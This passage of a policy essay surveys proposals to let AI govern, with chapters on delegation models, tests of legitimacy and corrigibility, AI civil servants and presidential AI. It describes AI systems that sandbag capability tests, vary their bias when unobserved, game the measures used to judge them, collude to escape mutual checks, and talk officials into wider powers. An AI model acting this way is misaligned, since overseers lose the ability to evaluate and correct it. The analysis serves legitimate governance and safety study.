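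If the ministers learned the right limit afterwards, they could measure the bias by subtracting that limit from the one the system had set. But the system is useful because it knows θ and they do not. The more it knows beyond what their scientists know, the more they gain from using it and the less they have to compare its decisions with. They could still look at averages. A constant bias of 0.1 would raise the average limit from 0.5 to 0.6, and after about 33 years the difference would be twice the standard error. This method works only if they know how often each value of θ occurs and the bias stays constant. *Random Cap* (2026), another study of delegation, treats constant bias as a more restrictive assumption than quadratic loss. A capable system could vary its bias, asking for too much only in years when nobody was likely to notice.

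In a new domain such as existential risk, the ministers may have no idea how often each situation will arise. He and colleagues study a principal in this position, who judges each rule by its worst possible result. If she has to fix the agent's powers in advance without randomizing, she should delegate fully when b is at most 0.5 and otherwise set the action at 0.5 herself. Ignorance thus raises the acceptable bias from 0.29 to 0.5, because a fixed decision could now be very wrong, even though the agent is no more trustworthy. She still needs to know at least an upper bound on b.

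Tests before deployment might supply one. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide abilities in a test but cannot fake abilities it lacks. If more capable systems are less biased, the tests work perfectly, because the most capable systems get the loosest ceilings and have no reason to hide anything. If more capable systems are more biased, the ministers would want to give them tighter ceilings, and these systems would do badly on purpose to avoid them. The tests then don't help, and the ministers can do no better than set a single ceiling for every system.

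In the model, a limited mandate is easier to justify than a general one. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent must see its values as almost perfectly aligned with her own, while delegating only decisions of a particular kind can be worthwhile despite significant misalignment. Much then depends on whether the limits would last, and on whether anyone could tell if the system was abusing its powers within them.

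### Reasons that citizens can follow

The public reason requirement that Estlund uses against rule by experts comes from John Rawls. Its most important part for Rost is that the justification must be accessible to all citizens.

Rost first applies this to *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court required warnings about the program's limitations and ruled that it could inform a sentence but not determine it. Journalists found large racial disparities in the predictions, and researchers later found them no better than predictions by untrained volunteers who had very little information. The developer treated the method as a trade secret, so defendants could not examine the reasoning behind their scores.

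COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could understand if the company disclosed it. Rost calls this problem opacity, meaning that people lack access to the reasoning or the tools to interpret it. He distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people have full access and still cannot follow the reasoning. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can understand it because she and the judge think in similar ways. Interpretability research might solve opacity, but it would not solve incomprehensibility. Rost expects any superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth using.

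This step is too quick, because a system can find an answer in one way and justify it in another. Nobody can follow the activity in a judge's brain either, so citizens assess the reasons in her written judgment. The superintelligence might work out in some impenetrable way that a cod stock is failing, and then point to survey data that any marine biologist can check. Public reason concerns that justification. Rost's case is much stronger where the justification itself depends on a forecast nobody can check, such as a forecast that closing the sea now will prevent a collapse in thirty years. The domain therefore matters a good deal, since people can go and look at a hidden factory that a treaty inspector finds, but have no comparable way to check a plan to make forty economies cooperate.

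Another route to legitimacy is Raz's service conception, the view that authority rests on helping people act on reasons they already have. People can have good reason to follow a doctor's advice without understanding her reasoning, but they need some way to judge her record. Rost considers this the most promising route for AI in government but sees two obstacles. The first, which also applies to Sætra's appeal to results, is that nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. If the cod recover, the cause may be the catch limits or a change in the current. The second is that the system could anticipate the measures by which people judge it. If ministers look at the number of fish in an annual survey, the system could protect the waters where the survey boats go.

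He gives a similar reply to the view that good results are enough to make a government legitimate, which he considers the best defence of rule by AI. Someone has to evaluate the results independently, which requires good measures. If the system is far more capable than people, it may be the only one able to judge whether a measure captures what they care about. This reply is valuable because it does not assume that participation matters or that citizens deserve reasons.

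### Answering for decisions and accepting correction

Rost assesses accountability using Bovens's three parts and compares the superintelligence with a central bank. Legislatures hand monetary policy to independent experts because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy too soon. In return, the bank publishes its minutes, its governor testifies before the legislature, and politicians choose the next governor. Legislators with a few staff economists can tell whether inflation is near its target and whether the governor's explanation makes sense. If the minutes are unhelpful, legislators still have the hearing and the appointment.

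The fishing countries could see the catch figures, but they might lack the tools to tell whether the system had caused a bad year. They could question it, but would have to assess answers from something far more capable than they are. Rost adds that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the agent is not a person. That is odd, since his own fourth condition allows human institutions to replace the system. The countries could buy another system from a different developer, but would struggle to tell whether it was better.

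Whether the system would let people replace it is a question of corrigibility, which Rost discusses using the example of the Roman dictator. In an emergency, the Senate could have a man appointed with full authority for up to six months, to preserve the constitution but not change it. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, the office worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had not. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to last and spread, as they did in many states during the twentieth century.

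He sees three ways in which a superintelligence might accept correction:

- It might value being corrected, but ensuring that it does is the alignment problem over again.
- Its design might make resistance impossible however clever it was, but nobody has shown how to do this at that level of ability.
- It might be unable to get round the controls, which he thinks contradicts the assumption that it is so capable.

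He leaves open a fourth, that a capable system might decide for itself that keeping people's trust is the best way to govern. This would depend on the system continuing to think so.

The contradiction Rost sees in the third way is less clear than he claims. A system could be better than any institution at ecology, law and diplomacy and still have no access to the power supply of the building that houses it. What it can do depends partly on what people have connected it to. Rost requires an override that people can use with the abilities they already have, and a switch meets that requirement. Deciding when to use it is harder. If the system warns that shutting it down for a month would ruin the fishery, ministers who cannot check the warning may leave it running, so it could stay on without resisting.

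### Freedom from unchecked power

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as non-domination. On his account, people are unfree if anyone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. A fisherman whose licence a minister can cancel on a whim has to keep the minister's goodwill, even if the minister is kind and renews the licence every year. To avoid domination, citizens need what Pettit calls contestatory control, meaning effective ways to challenge and direct those in power.

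Rost's example is the European Commission, an unelected body with considerable power to regulate the member states. Committees of national experts examine its measures, the European Parliament can revoke powers it has delegated to the Commission, courts review the Commission's acts, and the Council, in which national governments sit, shares in making the law. The political scientists Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix argue that these checks are not enough, because voters have no real political contest over the EU's direction. Some domination may therefore remain even where those who check the Commission are about as capable as its staff.

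With a superintelligence, all of these checks would face the same difficulty. National experts would have to evaluate proposals beyond their understanding, and judges would have to decide whether a system had exceeded powers whose use they could not fully follow. A republican usually responds to domination by reforming the institution. Rost thinks there is nothing to reform when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

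But ability alone does not give a system the power to interfere. A brilliant adviser with no budget, no staff and no right to issue orders has little capacity to cancel anyone's licence. In the fishing case, that capacity would depend on whether coastguards obey the system directly, whether a fisherman can challenge its decision in court, and whether the court can suspend the decision while it hears him. Institutions can change all three. Rost could answer that a superintelligence might talk officials into giving it what it lacked, and that a legal limit would do little to stop this. The worry is serious, but it does not follow from the gap in ability alone. It also depends on how persuasive such a system would be and how officials would respond, which evidence could settle.

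### How a mandate grows

Subsidiarity is the principle that authority should lie at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. It rests partly on effectiveness and partly on the idea that communities have reason to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better. Rost concedes that the argument from effectiveness supports giving a superintelligence the problems that nations cannot solve alone, but he questions whether its mandate would stay limited to those problems.

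The EU has a procedure for defending such limits. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft law breaches subsidiarity because it covers a matter that should be left to the member states. If their objections carry at least a third of the votes, they trigger a "yellow card", and the Commission must review the draft but may keep it. Parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked support in the Council, but did not accept that it had breached subsidiarity. Rost concludes that the procedure worked only because politics already favoured withdrawal.

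He describes three routes by which a superintelligence's mandate could grow:

- **Voluntary delegation.** Legislatures see the system do well and give it more to do. After the cod recover, the countries add shipping lanes, then offshore wind farms, then coastal planning.
- **Crisis.** The system acts beyond its powers in an emergency and legislatures approve afterwards because it worked. It might close the ports after an oil spill, for example.
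- **Unclear boundaries.** Problems do not stop where mandates do. Fish die from fertiliser that runs off farms, so a system responsible for fish has a reason to regulate farming.

Each route needs its own safeguard. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow voluntary delegation, rules agreed in advance would govern emergencies, and an independent body would settle disputes over boundaries. Rost expects all three to operate at once.

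Voluntary delegation is the hardest to object to, because elected legislatures approve every step. It is also where the economic model is most misleading. If the bias is 0.2 in every field, each new delegation, considered separately, reduces the expected loss from 0.083 to 0.04, so a sensible parliament would approve all of them. But the model counts only the quality of decisions. It ignores whether a parliament could still take powers back after it has given away twenty of them and the officials who used to exercise them have retired. Each delegation also brings the arrangement closer to the universal delegation for which Herrmann and colleagues require almost perfect alignment. Periodic reauthorisation, the fifth condition, would help only if refusing were still practical at the renewal date.

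### Checks that fail together

The last test is resilience, or whether the rest of government can carry on if the institution fails. Rost's example is financial regulation. Before the crisis of 2007–2008, national supervisors worked separately, banks held too little capital and nobody watched the system as a whole, so problems in one place worsened problems elsewhere. Reformers then added layers of oversight, but the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, has no enforcement power. He infers that resilience has to be designed in beforehand, because the interests that made a system fragile also shape its repair. A single superintelligence would be a single point of failure, and its intelligence would not help if the fault lay in its goals.

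He describes regulation before the crisis as both fragmented and centralised, which is hard to follow. The fragmentation is more instructive, since it means that many separate supervisors can still fail at the same time.

Rost argues that the checks in existing institutions are largely independent, and weakness in one can leave the others intact. But with a superintelligence, legitimacy requires people to understand its reasons, accountability requires them to evaluate its performance, and non-domination requires them to contest its decisions. All three depend on people's ability to judge the system for themselves, so if people lose that ability, they lose all three checks together.

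Suppose a parliamentary committee, a court and an audit office each miss one serious abuse in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same abuse only once in a thousand cases. If they all rely on the same understanding of the system and so miss the same abuses, one in ten will get past all of them. A fourth body that relied on that understanding would not catch any more, but fishermen who report what they find in the water might, because they have a different source of knowledge.

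Rost sorts the six failures by what it would take to repair them:

| Kind of failure | What it would take to repair | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Technical progress, with the five conditions unchanged | Accountability, corrigibility |
| Design-tractable | Better institutions, using existing political theory | Subsidiarity, resilience |
| Theory-requiring | New theories of justified power | Legitimacy, non-domination |

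He calls the four failures in the lower two rows structural because they would persist in any version of the arrangement. He admits that the sorting is debatable. If a superintelligence's reasoning proved merely opaque, the legitimacy failure would become contingent. He also suspects that accountability is misplaced, since its three parts fail together for a reason that better technology may not remove. Non-domination might belong one row higher if institutions can control what the system is able to reach.

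### Whether the verdict is built in

Rost took his tests from democratic and republican theory, which already values reasons that citizens can follow and power that they can contest. The tests could seem rigged against a system that by definition exceeds everyone's understanding. Rost answers that rigged tests would have failed every existing institution, whereas his give varied results. He finds that central banks largely satisfy accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy.

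This answer does not meet the objection, because a test can distinguish well among human institutions and still be one that every superintelligence fails by definition. He also applies only one test to each institution, so his examples cannot show that an institution's results on the six tests vary independently. And he calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to sustain the usual mechanisms of government, which makes it true by definition that these mechanisms fail under a radical gap. It remains open whether a system that met his first condition would create such a gap in a given domain, and the answer could well differ between counting fish and managing an economy.

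His other, better answer is to state the commitments openly and consider, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the superintelligence or with the theory. On this reading, the paper makes the conditional claim that anyone who holds these democratic values and accepts the arrangement must explain how people can control a ruler they cannot evaluate. Those who care only about results can reject the values, but they still have to explain who would check the results. He also notes that a flat "obviously not" would hide which of the failures engineers or constitution-writers could fix.

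### Several superintelligences

Rost considers a single system because it is the simplest case, and suggests that several systems with different goals could check one another. He expects this to help most with resilience and non-domination, although it would mean giving up the unified higher tier he describes.

Bergemann and colleagues offer some theoretical support. In one of their examples, a designer rewards each AI agent partly according to how well its report predicts the others' reports. If the agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, and the designer can make rewards as large as she likes at no cost, she can bring about any outcome. In another example, a weak AI monitor that does not know the right action chooses the rewards for a stronger system. The designer can restrict the monitor's choices so that the stronger system always does what people want, even if both are biased.

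They describe these examples as deliberately stylised, and the assumptions leave out much of Rost's problem. The weak monitor can observe the stronger system's bias, which the fishing ministers could not do. The agents also care about whatever rewards the designer sets, and keeping a superintelligence responsive to those rewards is already most of what corrigibility requires. Several systems might stop checking one another if they found they could all do better by cooperating. Citizens who could not follow one system's reasoning would also be no better able to judge an argument among three.

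Still, a disagreement between two systems would be as useful a warning to ministers as one between two economists. If one recommended a catch limit of 0.3 and the other 0.7, the ministers would know that at least one was wrong by 0.2 or more. They could then choose a cautious limit and pay for another survey. They would learn less from agreement, since both systems might have the same flaws.

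## AGI as the civil service

An AGI could come to govern without the constitutional mandate that Rost imagines. Agencies already exercise much of a modern state's power, and they could hand an AGI one kind of case after another until officials had little left to decide. Bullock and colleagues expect agencies to have strong reasons to do this once AGI exists, and ask whether a free society would survive it.

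### The narrow corridor

They borrow their framework from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on a balance between state and society. The state must be strong enough to keep order, protect rights and provide services, and citizens strong enough to restrain it. If society is too weak, a "despotic Leviathan" suppresses it (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state). If the state is too weak, it becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect anyone. Free societies occupy the corridor between these extremes, which is narrow because officials and organised citizens both keep trying to increase their own power. The balance also differs between countries, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions.

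New technology can upset the balance. Bullock and colleagues cite van Noort's argument that manufacturing jobs made democracy more likely because they made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to analyse every camera feed continuously, and would need fewer people to carry out its orders. But if companies and private citizens adopted AGI faster than ministries, they could hide their affairs behind elaborate financial structures and false identities, or generate more activity than officials could follow.

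Some agencies may already have a mild form of this overload. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge in demand, mostly because language models make text so easy to produce. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, saw their caseload rise by 55 percent in 2025 and largely blame AI-generated claims. The evidence is suggestive at best, since only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. But an agency facing such a surge has a reason to automate its own side of the exchange, and a government that automates to avoid becoming absent could end up building the system a despotic government would need.

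### From artificial discretion to artificial bureaucrats

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) proposed a limit on such automation in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*. They define artificial discretion as the use of AI to augment or automate officials' discretion. An agency might use AI to turn images or text into structured data, to find patterns and make predictions, or to remove people from a task altogether. They think full automation suits tasks that need little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets. They would use AI only to support work that needs more discretion, such as intervening in a domestic dispute, where a police officer has procedures to follow but many more lawful choices.

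Young and colleagues set this limit because they doubted the quality of AI's work. They thought that at some level of discretion people would still do better, but nobody knew where that level was, so they advised agencies to "tread carefully". But they saw "no economic rationale" for preferring human labour. In their analysis, AI is more efficient than people at any task it can complete, however much discretion the task requires. They also observed that officials make inaccurate predictions about which children need foster care, get tired, treat similar people differently and sometimes take bribes.

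Bullock and Kim (2020) introduced the artificial bureaucrat, an AI agent that works in an agency alongside people. At first, the people would contribute intuition and a sense of context. Bullock and colleagues expect the agents to learn this unwritten knowledge on the job, until the people mostly choose goals and check results.

AGI would remove the doubt about quality almost by definition. If a system matches skilled experts at nearly every cognitive task, there is no obvious level of discretion at which it would do worse work than an official. It would also be cheaper and easier to scale, so an agency that kept using people would pay more for slower and poorer decisions. Bullock and colleagues therefore think good government would seem to require automation, with an AI agent as the default for most tasks.

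The argument is sound on quality and cost, but Young and colleagues used five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility, which includes whether the public accepts the arrangement as legitimate. Greater ability mainly affects effectiveness and efficiency, and it could make a system harder to manage. Some countries also restrict automated discretion by law, however well the software performs.

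An agency may also fail to act on good work. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose model identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. A more capable model would have found the same firms. An AGI with power over the whole process might have fixed the problem, but it would need much more authority than it takes to spot fraud.

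*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) raises the deeper objection that bureaucracy depends on officials being moral agents. Officials agree to be more predictable and to set aside some of their own convictions, and agencies can hold them to this bargain because people respond to incentives and discipline. An AI may have no comparable interests to bargain with. A defender could reply that the bargain is only a way to get reliable conduct, which training might also produce. But the agency would then depend on training it may be unable to inspect, and Bullock and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether AI agents can reliably emulate officials' loyalties.

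### The single decision

Bullock and colleagues examine gains and concerns at three levels, starting with the individual case. Their main example of a gain is fairer auditing of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. An AGI could make audits cheaper and disregard minor discrepancies that now trigger them. The result would depend on how the tax authority used the cheaper audits. If it audited everyone, it would eliminate the disparity in audit rates between rich and poor taxpayers, but it would also investigate every low-paid worker who claimed the credit.

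Automation could also make decisions more consistent, so that a claimant's income no longer depends on which caseworker opens the file. According to the summary in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* argues that automating the work of street-level officials promotes freedom and equality, and deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law.

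In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) is less enthusiastic about uniformity. She finds that AI systems often behave like indifferent street-level officials, which can give a whole agency the same moral disposition. If a rule is hurting people it was never meant for, someone in an office of forty caseworkers will probably notice, whereas forty copies of one model might all miss it. Bullock and colleagues similarly worry that a flaw in a model shared by many agencies could harm people across all of them faster than local oversight could respond.

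They are more optimistic about responsiveness, because a more general system should cope better with unfamiliar situations. But they note that the economists Korinek and Juelfs predict some "nostalgic" jobs will survive because people prefer a human to decide, especially on serious moral matters. That word is unfair if the preference rests on a view about who has the right to decide.

### Perfect enforcement

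When monitoring is expensive, governments overlook most minor offences. AGI could make it so cheap that they punish every one. Bullock and colleagues call this perfect enforcement. They illustrate it with a 2022 recall in which the US road safety regulator objected to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software because it made rolling stops, slowing down at stop signs without halting. Human drivers often do this when a junction is empty. In their account, the law forbids it so that traffic officers have discretion over the unusual cases. Self-driving software made every rolling stop visible to the regulator, which then demanded a level of compliance that would seem draconian if applied to people.

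The certainty of punishment can greatly change a law's effect, as a hypothetical example shows. If the fine for a rolling stop is $200 and police catch one in 500, each one costs a driver 40 cents on average. If cameras catch them all, a driver who does it once a day owes $73,000 a year. The legislature never chose that penalty, although the text of the law is the same.

The example is indirect, since the AI was driving the car and the regulator was enforcing the law. But it shows that leniency requires permission as well as ability. An AGI could learn when a sensible officer would overlook a violation, but a regulator would have to approve, openly and in advance, a policy of letting people break the law, and in Tesla's case the regulator refused. Bullock and colleagues hope that automation will expose badly written laws and force legislatures to reform them. That may happen, though an agency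 can deploy new software much faster than a parliament can revise a traffic code.

### The agency

For a single agency, they imagine two designs. In one, a single AGI runs the whole organisation, using copies of itself that handle cases in parallel and share information. This is the extreme form of Bovens and Zouridis's system-level bureaucracy. The other keeps the structure that the sociologist Max Weber described, with defined offices, a hierarchy and written records, but puts AGI agents in the posts. They expect these agents to be faster, more dispassionate and more predictable than people, and better at applying complex law. Agents from different ministries might also negotiate budgets, and front-line decisions would follow the legislature's intent more closely.

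The Weberian design has an advantage for oversight that the proposal does not develop. An auditor could read what one office sent another, and an office could refuse an improper request. This advantage would shrink if every post held a copy of the same model.

They worry about systems that pursue goals at odds with public welfare or manipulate the government to preserve their own influence. But they think centralised control may be the most important organisational danger, and it would arise even if the technology worked. If people can control an AGI and nobody has deliberately spread that control, a few people will end up making the decisions. Better methods of controlling AGI would therefore make this problem worse, most obviously where one leader commands the whole administration.

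Seipel (2020) makes a similar argument about existing AI, which he thinks concentrates unchecked power in an agency's leadership. He proposes that Congress require agencies to bargain with their employees' unions over any decision to use AI. This would give staff some influence during the transition to AI, but little once it had replaced them.

### Democratic direction

The last level concerns how citizens tell the government what to do. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", programs that predict a citizen's political preferences and could vote on her behalf. Current versions rely on little more than demographic data and a series of choices between pairs of policies. If a twin represented a citizen's interests in 99 percent of cases, they think it would be reasonable to use it as a proxy when she lacked the time or knowledge to take part. An AGI could also draft proposals and rank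 them using the twins' feedback, which would leave elected representatives to oversee the system.

Twins that are right 99 percent of the time could still mislead the government if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose that a million twins vote on 300 questions a year and each gets three wrong. Mistakes scattered at random will barely affect the totals, but twins that run on the same model may all be wrong about the same three questions, and the government will then hear the opposite of what the public thinks on each of them. Checking the 99 percent figure would also require citizens to work out their own views and compare them with the twins' votes, which is the effort the twins were supposed to spare them.

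Bullock and colleagues themselves raise concerns about accuracy. They also worry that a misaligned system could manipulate democratic input and that people might lose some dignity by giving up their part in a common project.

### Casework in 2025 and 2026

Governments use AI much more than they did when Bullock and colleagues examined the federal inventory. The 2025 edition listed 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). The uses with published results are still closer to artificial discretion than to artificial bureaucrats.

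The Kansas labour department's new platform decides some claims automatically and leaves staff the cases that require judgement, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). About 90 percent of people seeking help can now get it online, and training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that agents scanning regulatory documents helped Virginia cut permit processing times by nearly 80 percent. It also describes a World Economic Forum framework that rates half of 70 government functions as ready for agents, led by appointments, document checks and public information, none of which needs much discretion.

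The Department of Veterans Affairs has used automation in more contested work. Its Automated Decision Support system helped reduce the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. The department reported 94 percent accuracy on individual issues but only 83 percent on whole claims. One claim can contain several issues, and if errors are independent, a claim with three issues will be entirely right 83 percent of the time (0.94³). High accuracy on each issue can therefore still leave about one veteran in six with a mistake in their decision. The figures do not show whether software or staff made the mistakes, or whether the older, slower process made fewer.

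Some evidence also supports keeping caseworkers and giving them better tools. In an evaluation with 125 benefits caseworkers, a chatbot that answers policy questions improved the accuracy of their decisions by about 40 percent, and helped most with complex cases and inexperienced staff. The figure comes from the developer and is reported in ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers*. The evaluation does not settle what an AGI should do, because an AGI might outperform a caseworker using the chatbot.

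### Three seconds per decision

If agencies automate work that needs judgement, they will probably still want an official's approval. Suppose one official has to sign off 10,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day. Even without a break, she has only 2.88 seconds for each decision. To give each decision five minutes, the agency would need about 104 officials.

The ratio is plausible. FedTech reports that the agency running Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, or 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day per investigator. About 250 models flag suspicious billing, and lawyers and investigators spend hours on the riskiest cases rather than trying to read every claim.

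More time would not necessarily make the signature meaningful. Over two months, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four felony cases after using generative AI to write or proofread them. The prosecutor in three of the cases said she had not known such systems could invent citations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). Although her name was on the documents, she could not say with certainty which errors came from the AI, which from her own drafting and which from the effects of an illness.

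The official with 10,000 decisions a day could instead spend her day checking a random 96 of them, at five minutes each. If the system gets 2 percent of cases wrong, it makes 200 mistakes a day, and she will find about two of them, or none on one day in seven. After 20 working days she will have checked 1,920 files and can put the error rate at roughly 1.4 to 2.6 percent, enough to notice if the system suddenly gets much worse. The Social Security Administration's AI chief, Brian Peltier, recommends this kind of continuous checking in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, because agents can do things nobody expects. But about 3,960 of the month's 4,000 wrong decisions would still go uncorrected.

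Random sampling is also poor at finding harm to small groups. If one claimant in 1,000 has a rare illness and the system wrongly refuses all such claimants, her monthly sample will include about two of them, and the overall error rate will rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. She could sample rare illnesses separately, but only if she already knew which ones to check.

Claimants often know when a decision is wrong, and their appeals can both correct it and alert the agency to a problem that its sample missed. However, people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal, and many who are wrongly refused give up. AI assistants may help them persist, which would add to the agency's work. If half of its 10,000 daily decisions are refusals and a tenth of those people appeal, the agency has 500 appeals a day. If each takes an hour, they would occupy more than 60 officials and use up much of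 the labour that automation saved. The agency could charge a fee, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures, though quick to introduce, often make access less equal. It could also let the AGI hear the appeals, but the AGI might repeat its original error.

Checking a sample of decisions or hearing appeals is unlikely to reveal a fault in the system's goals. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible results when the important choices were made earlier, in the system's design. In his hypothetical city, software sends more police to districts with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents, which seem to confirm the software's predictions. A reviewer could approve every patrol without seeing the problem, but an audit could find it by examining what the system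 optimises, who chose that objective and how the results differ between districts.

Much depends on who does the audit. The Nevada County prosecutors' office said a review of 18 months of cases found no pattern of AI errors beyond the four it had acknowledged. More than 20 AI experts urged the appeals court to order a deeper investigation, and in August 2026 the court appointed a judge to consider sanctions.

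### Recommendations and how to test them

Bullock and colleagues want governments to invest in privacy technology and in research that explains how AI systems work. They recommend "hybrid" institutions that combine AGI with human judgement, clear democratic oversight of artificial bureaucrats, and new ways for citizens to take part. They also want officials to use forecasting and scenario planning, and to test new arrangements on a small scale first.

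The privacy proposal, which is to use techniques that share one attribute of a dataset without revealing the rest, is specific enough to test. A benefits agency might learn that an applicant's savings are below the limit without seeing his bank statements. Engineers can check whether that works and whether the agency can recover anything more. A town could likewise test digital twins by comparing their votes with those of the residents they represent.

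The advice on hybrid institutions is so vague that any office with one official and one AI system could claim to follow it. Santoro more concretely proposes limits on what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone, along with thresholds that pause it automatically. Vendors would have to demonstrate these limits before winning a contract. Many agencies have yet to take simpler precautions. PYMNTS reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot AI agents, while fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting them down.

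An agency could test human sign-off by planting files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the officials catch. If they caught 90 in 100 when they spent five minutes on each file, but 4 in 100 when they spent three seconds, the agency would know how much time officials need to review a file properly. The test would cover only errors that people can recognise and plant, so a good score would not show how well officials could detect the mistakes of a system much more capable than they are.

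## A chief executive who commands AI agents

The centralised control that Bullock and colleagues feared within an agency would be most extreme if a head of government commanded the entire administration through AI agents. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how a US president could come close to this. Rozenshtein, who teaches law, learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern when he worked as a national security lawyer in the Justice Department.

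### Five routes to a stronger president

The US Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a single president. Supporters of the unitary executive theory infer that the president must control everyone who exercises that power, mainly by being free to dismiss them.

Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* sets out the democratic case for unitary executive theory. Voters can punish a president at the next election, but they have little control over the head of an independent agency whom the president cannot dismiss. In practice, no president has fully controlled even the officials he could dismiss. The federal government has nearly 3 million employees. In 1952 Harry Truman joked that Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

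Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this practical obstacle. He describes five mechanisms, four that widen what a president can do and one that tightens the president's control over how officials carry it out.

Courts usually defer to presidents who invoke emergencies. Rozenshtein argues that past emergencies were rare and temporary, but that AI will make it so easy for foreign enemies to attack power grids and banks that the threat will be permanent. A president might order all network traffic monitored during a 48-hour attack and then leave the system running. The contrast with the past is weaker than he suggests, because by his own count more than 40 declared national emergencies are still in force.

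Bullock and colleagues feared that perfect enforcement would be harsh, but it would also strengthen the president. The Constitution requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and courts have let agencies overlook violations because staff are scarce. Once AI can find every expired visa and draft an order for each, a president could argue that he may, or even must, pursue them all.

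The third mechanism is control of information. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and no existing doctrine limits how much the government can say. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which a government system sends a worried parent in Ohio fake local crime figures and warnings about police funding, and tells the law student next door that partisans are undermining due process.

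In national security, AI systems that nobody can fully explain are also kept secret, a combination the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". Their speed makes oversight even harder. In Rozenshtein's example, a foreign AI probes the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects it within milliseconds, chooses to counterattack under authority that people delegated in advance, and disrupts the attackers' air defences within three minutes. The president decides nothing and learns of all this at breakfast, yet Rozenshtein counts it as a gain in presidential power. Her office has become more powerful, but she has lost control of it, which is closer to government by AI than to one-person rule.

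The fifth mechanism is what Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would use it to check every memo and recommendation against the president's priorities. He and the law professor Jack Goldsmith discuss such a system as a presidential "oracle" in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Functions). Even a diligent president has time for only perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could produce a presidential opinion on wetlands permits or organic food labels. Staff would keep it accurate by asking the president about a few of its decisions.

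Rozenshtein calls this the absurd but logical conclusion of the unitary executive theory. The theory's supporters could reasonably disagree, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, not to a forecast of what he would have wanted. If a president has never thought about wetlands, he has no opinion for the model to pass on, so the decision comes from the model or whoever trained it.

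### Advice that flows upwards

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, replies in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli expects the larger change to come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office. Specialised agents, perhaps one for each department, would draw on classified and public data, and the president would consult them through one interface. During the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island, such a system might have improved the intelligence and advised President Kennedy on what to do.

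DiNapoli considers this inevitable because company executives and federal employees already use AI, and a president will not want to fall behind them. That shows presidents will face pressure to adopt such a model, but not that all of them will adopt it. His legal argument is more useful. Most current limits on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict the surveillance data a president could use, and Congress could make funding conditional on keeping records of the president's questions and the model's answers.

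Some presidential acts also cannot be delegated. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has concluded, for example, that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. But a president could sign every bill himself, and so seem to comply, while always following the model's advice. DiNapoli cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of AI insights, and another 38 percent would trust AI to make business decisions for them. The survey is weak evidence of how presidents would act, since it covers company executives and records only what they said they would do. Still, a president could approve decisions without making them, like the official who signs 10,000 benefit decisions a day, and he has no superior who might notice.

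### How much of this works without AGI

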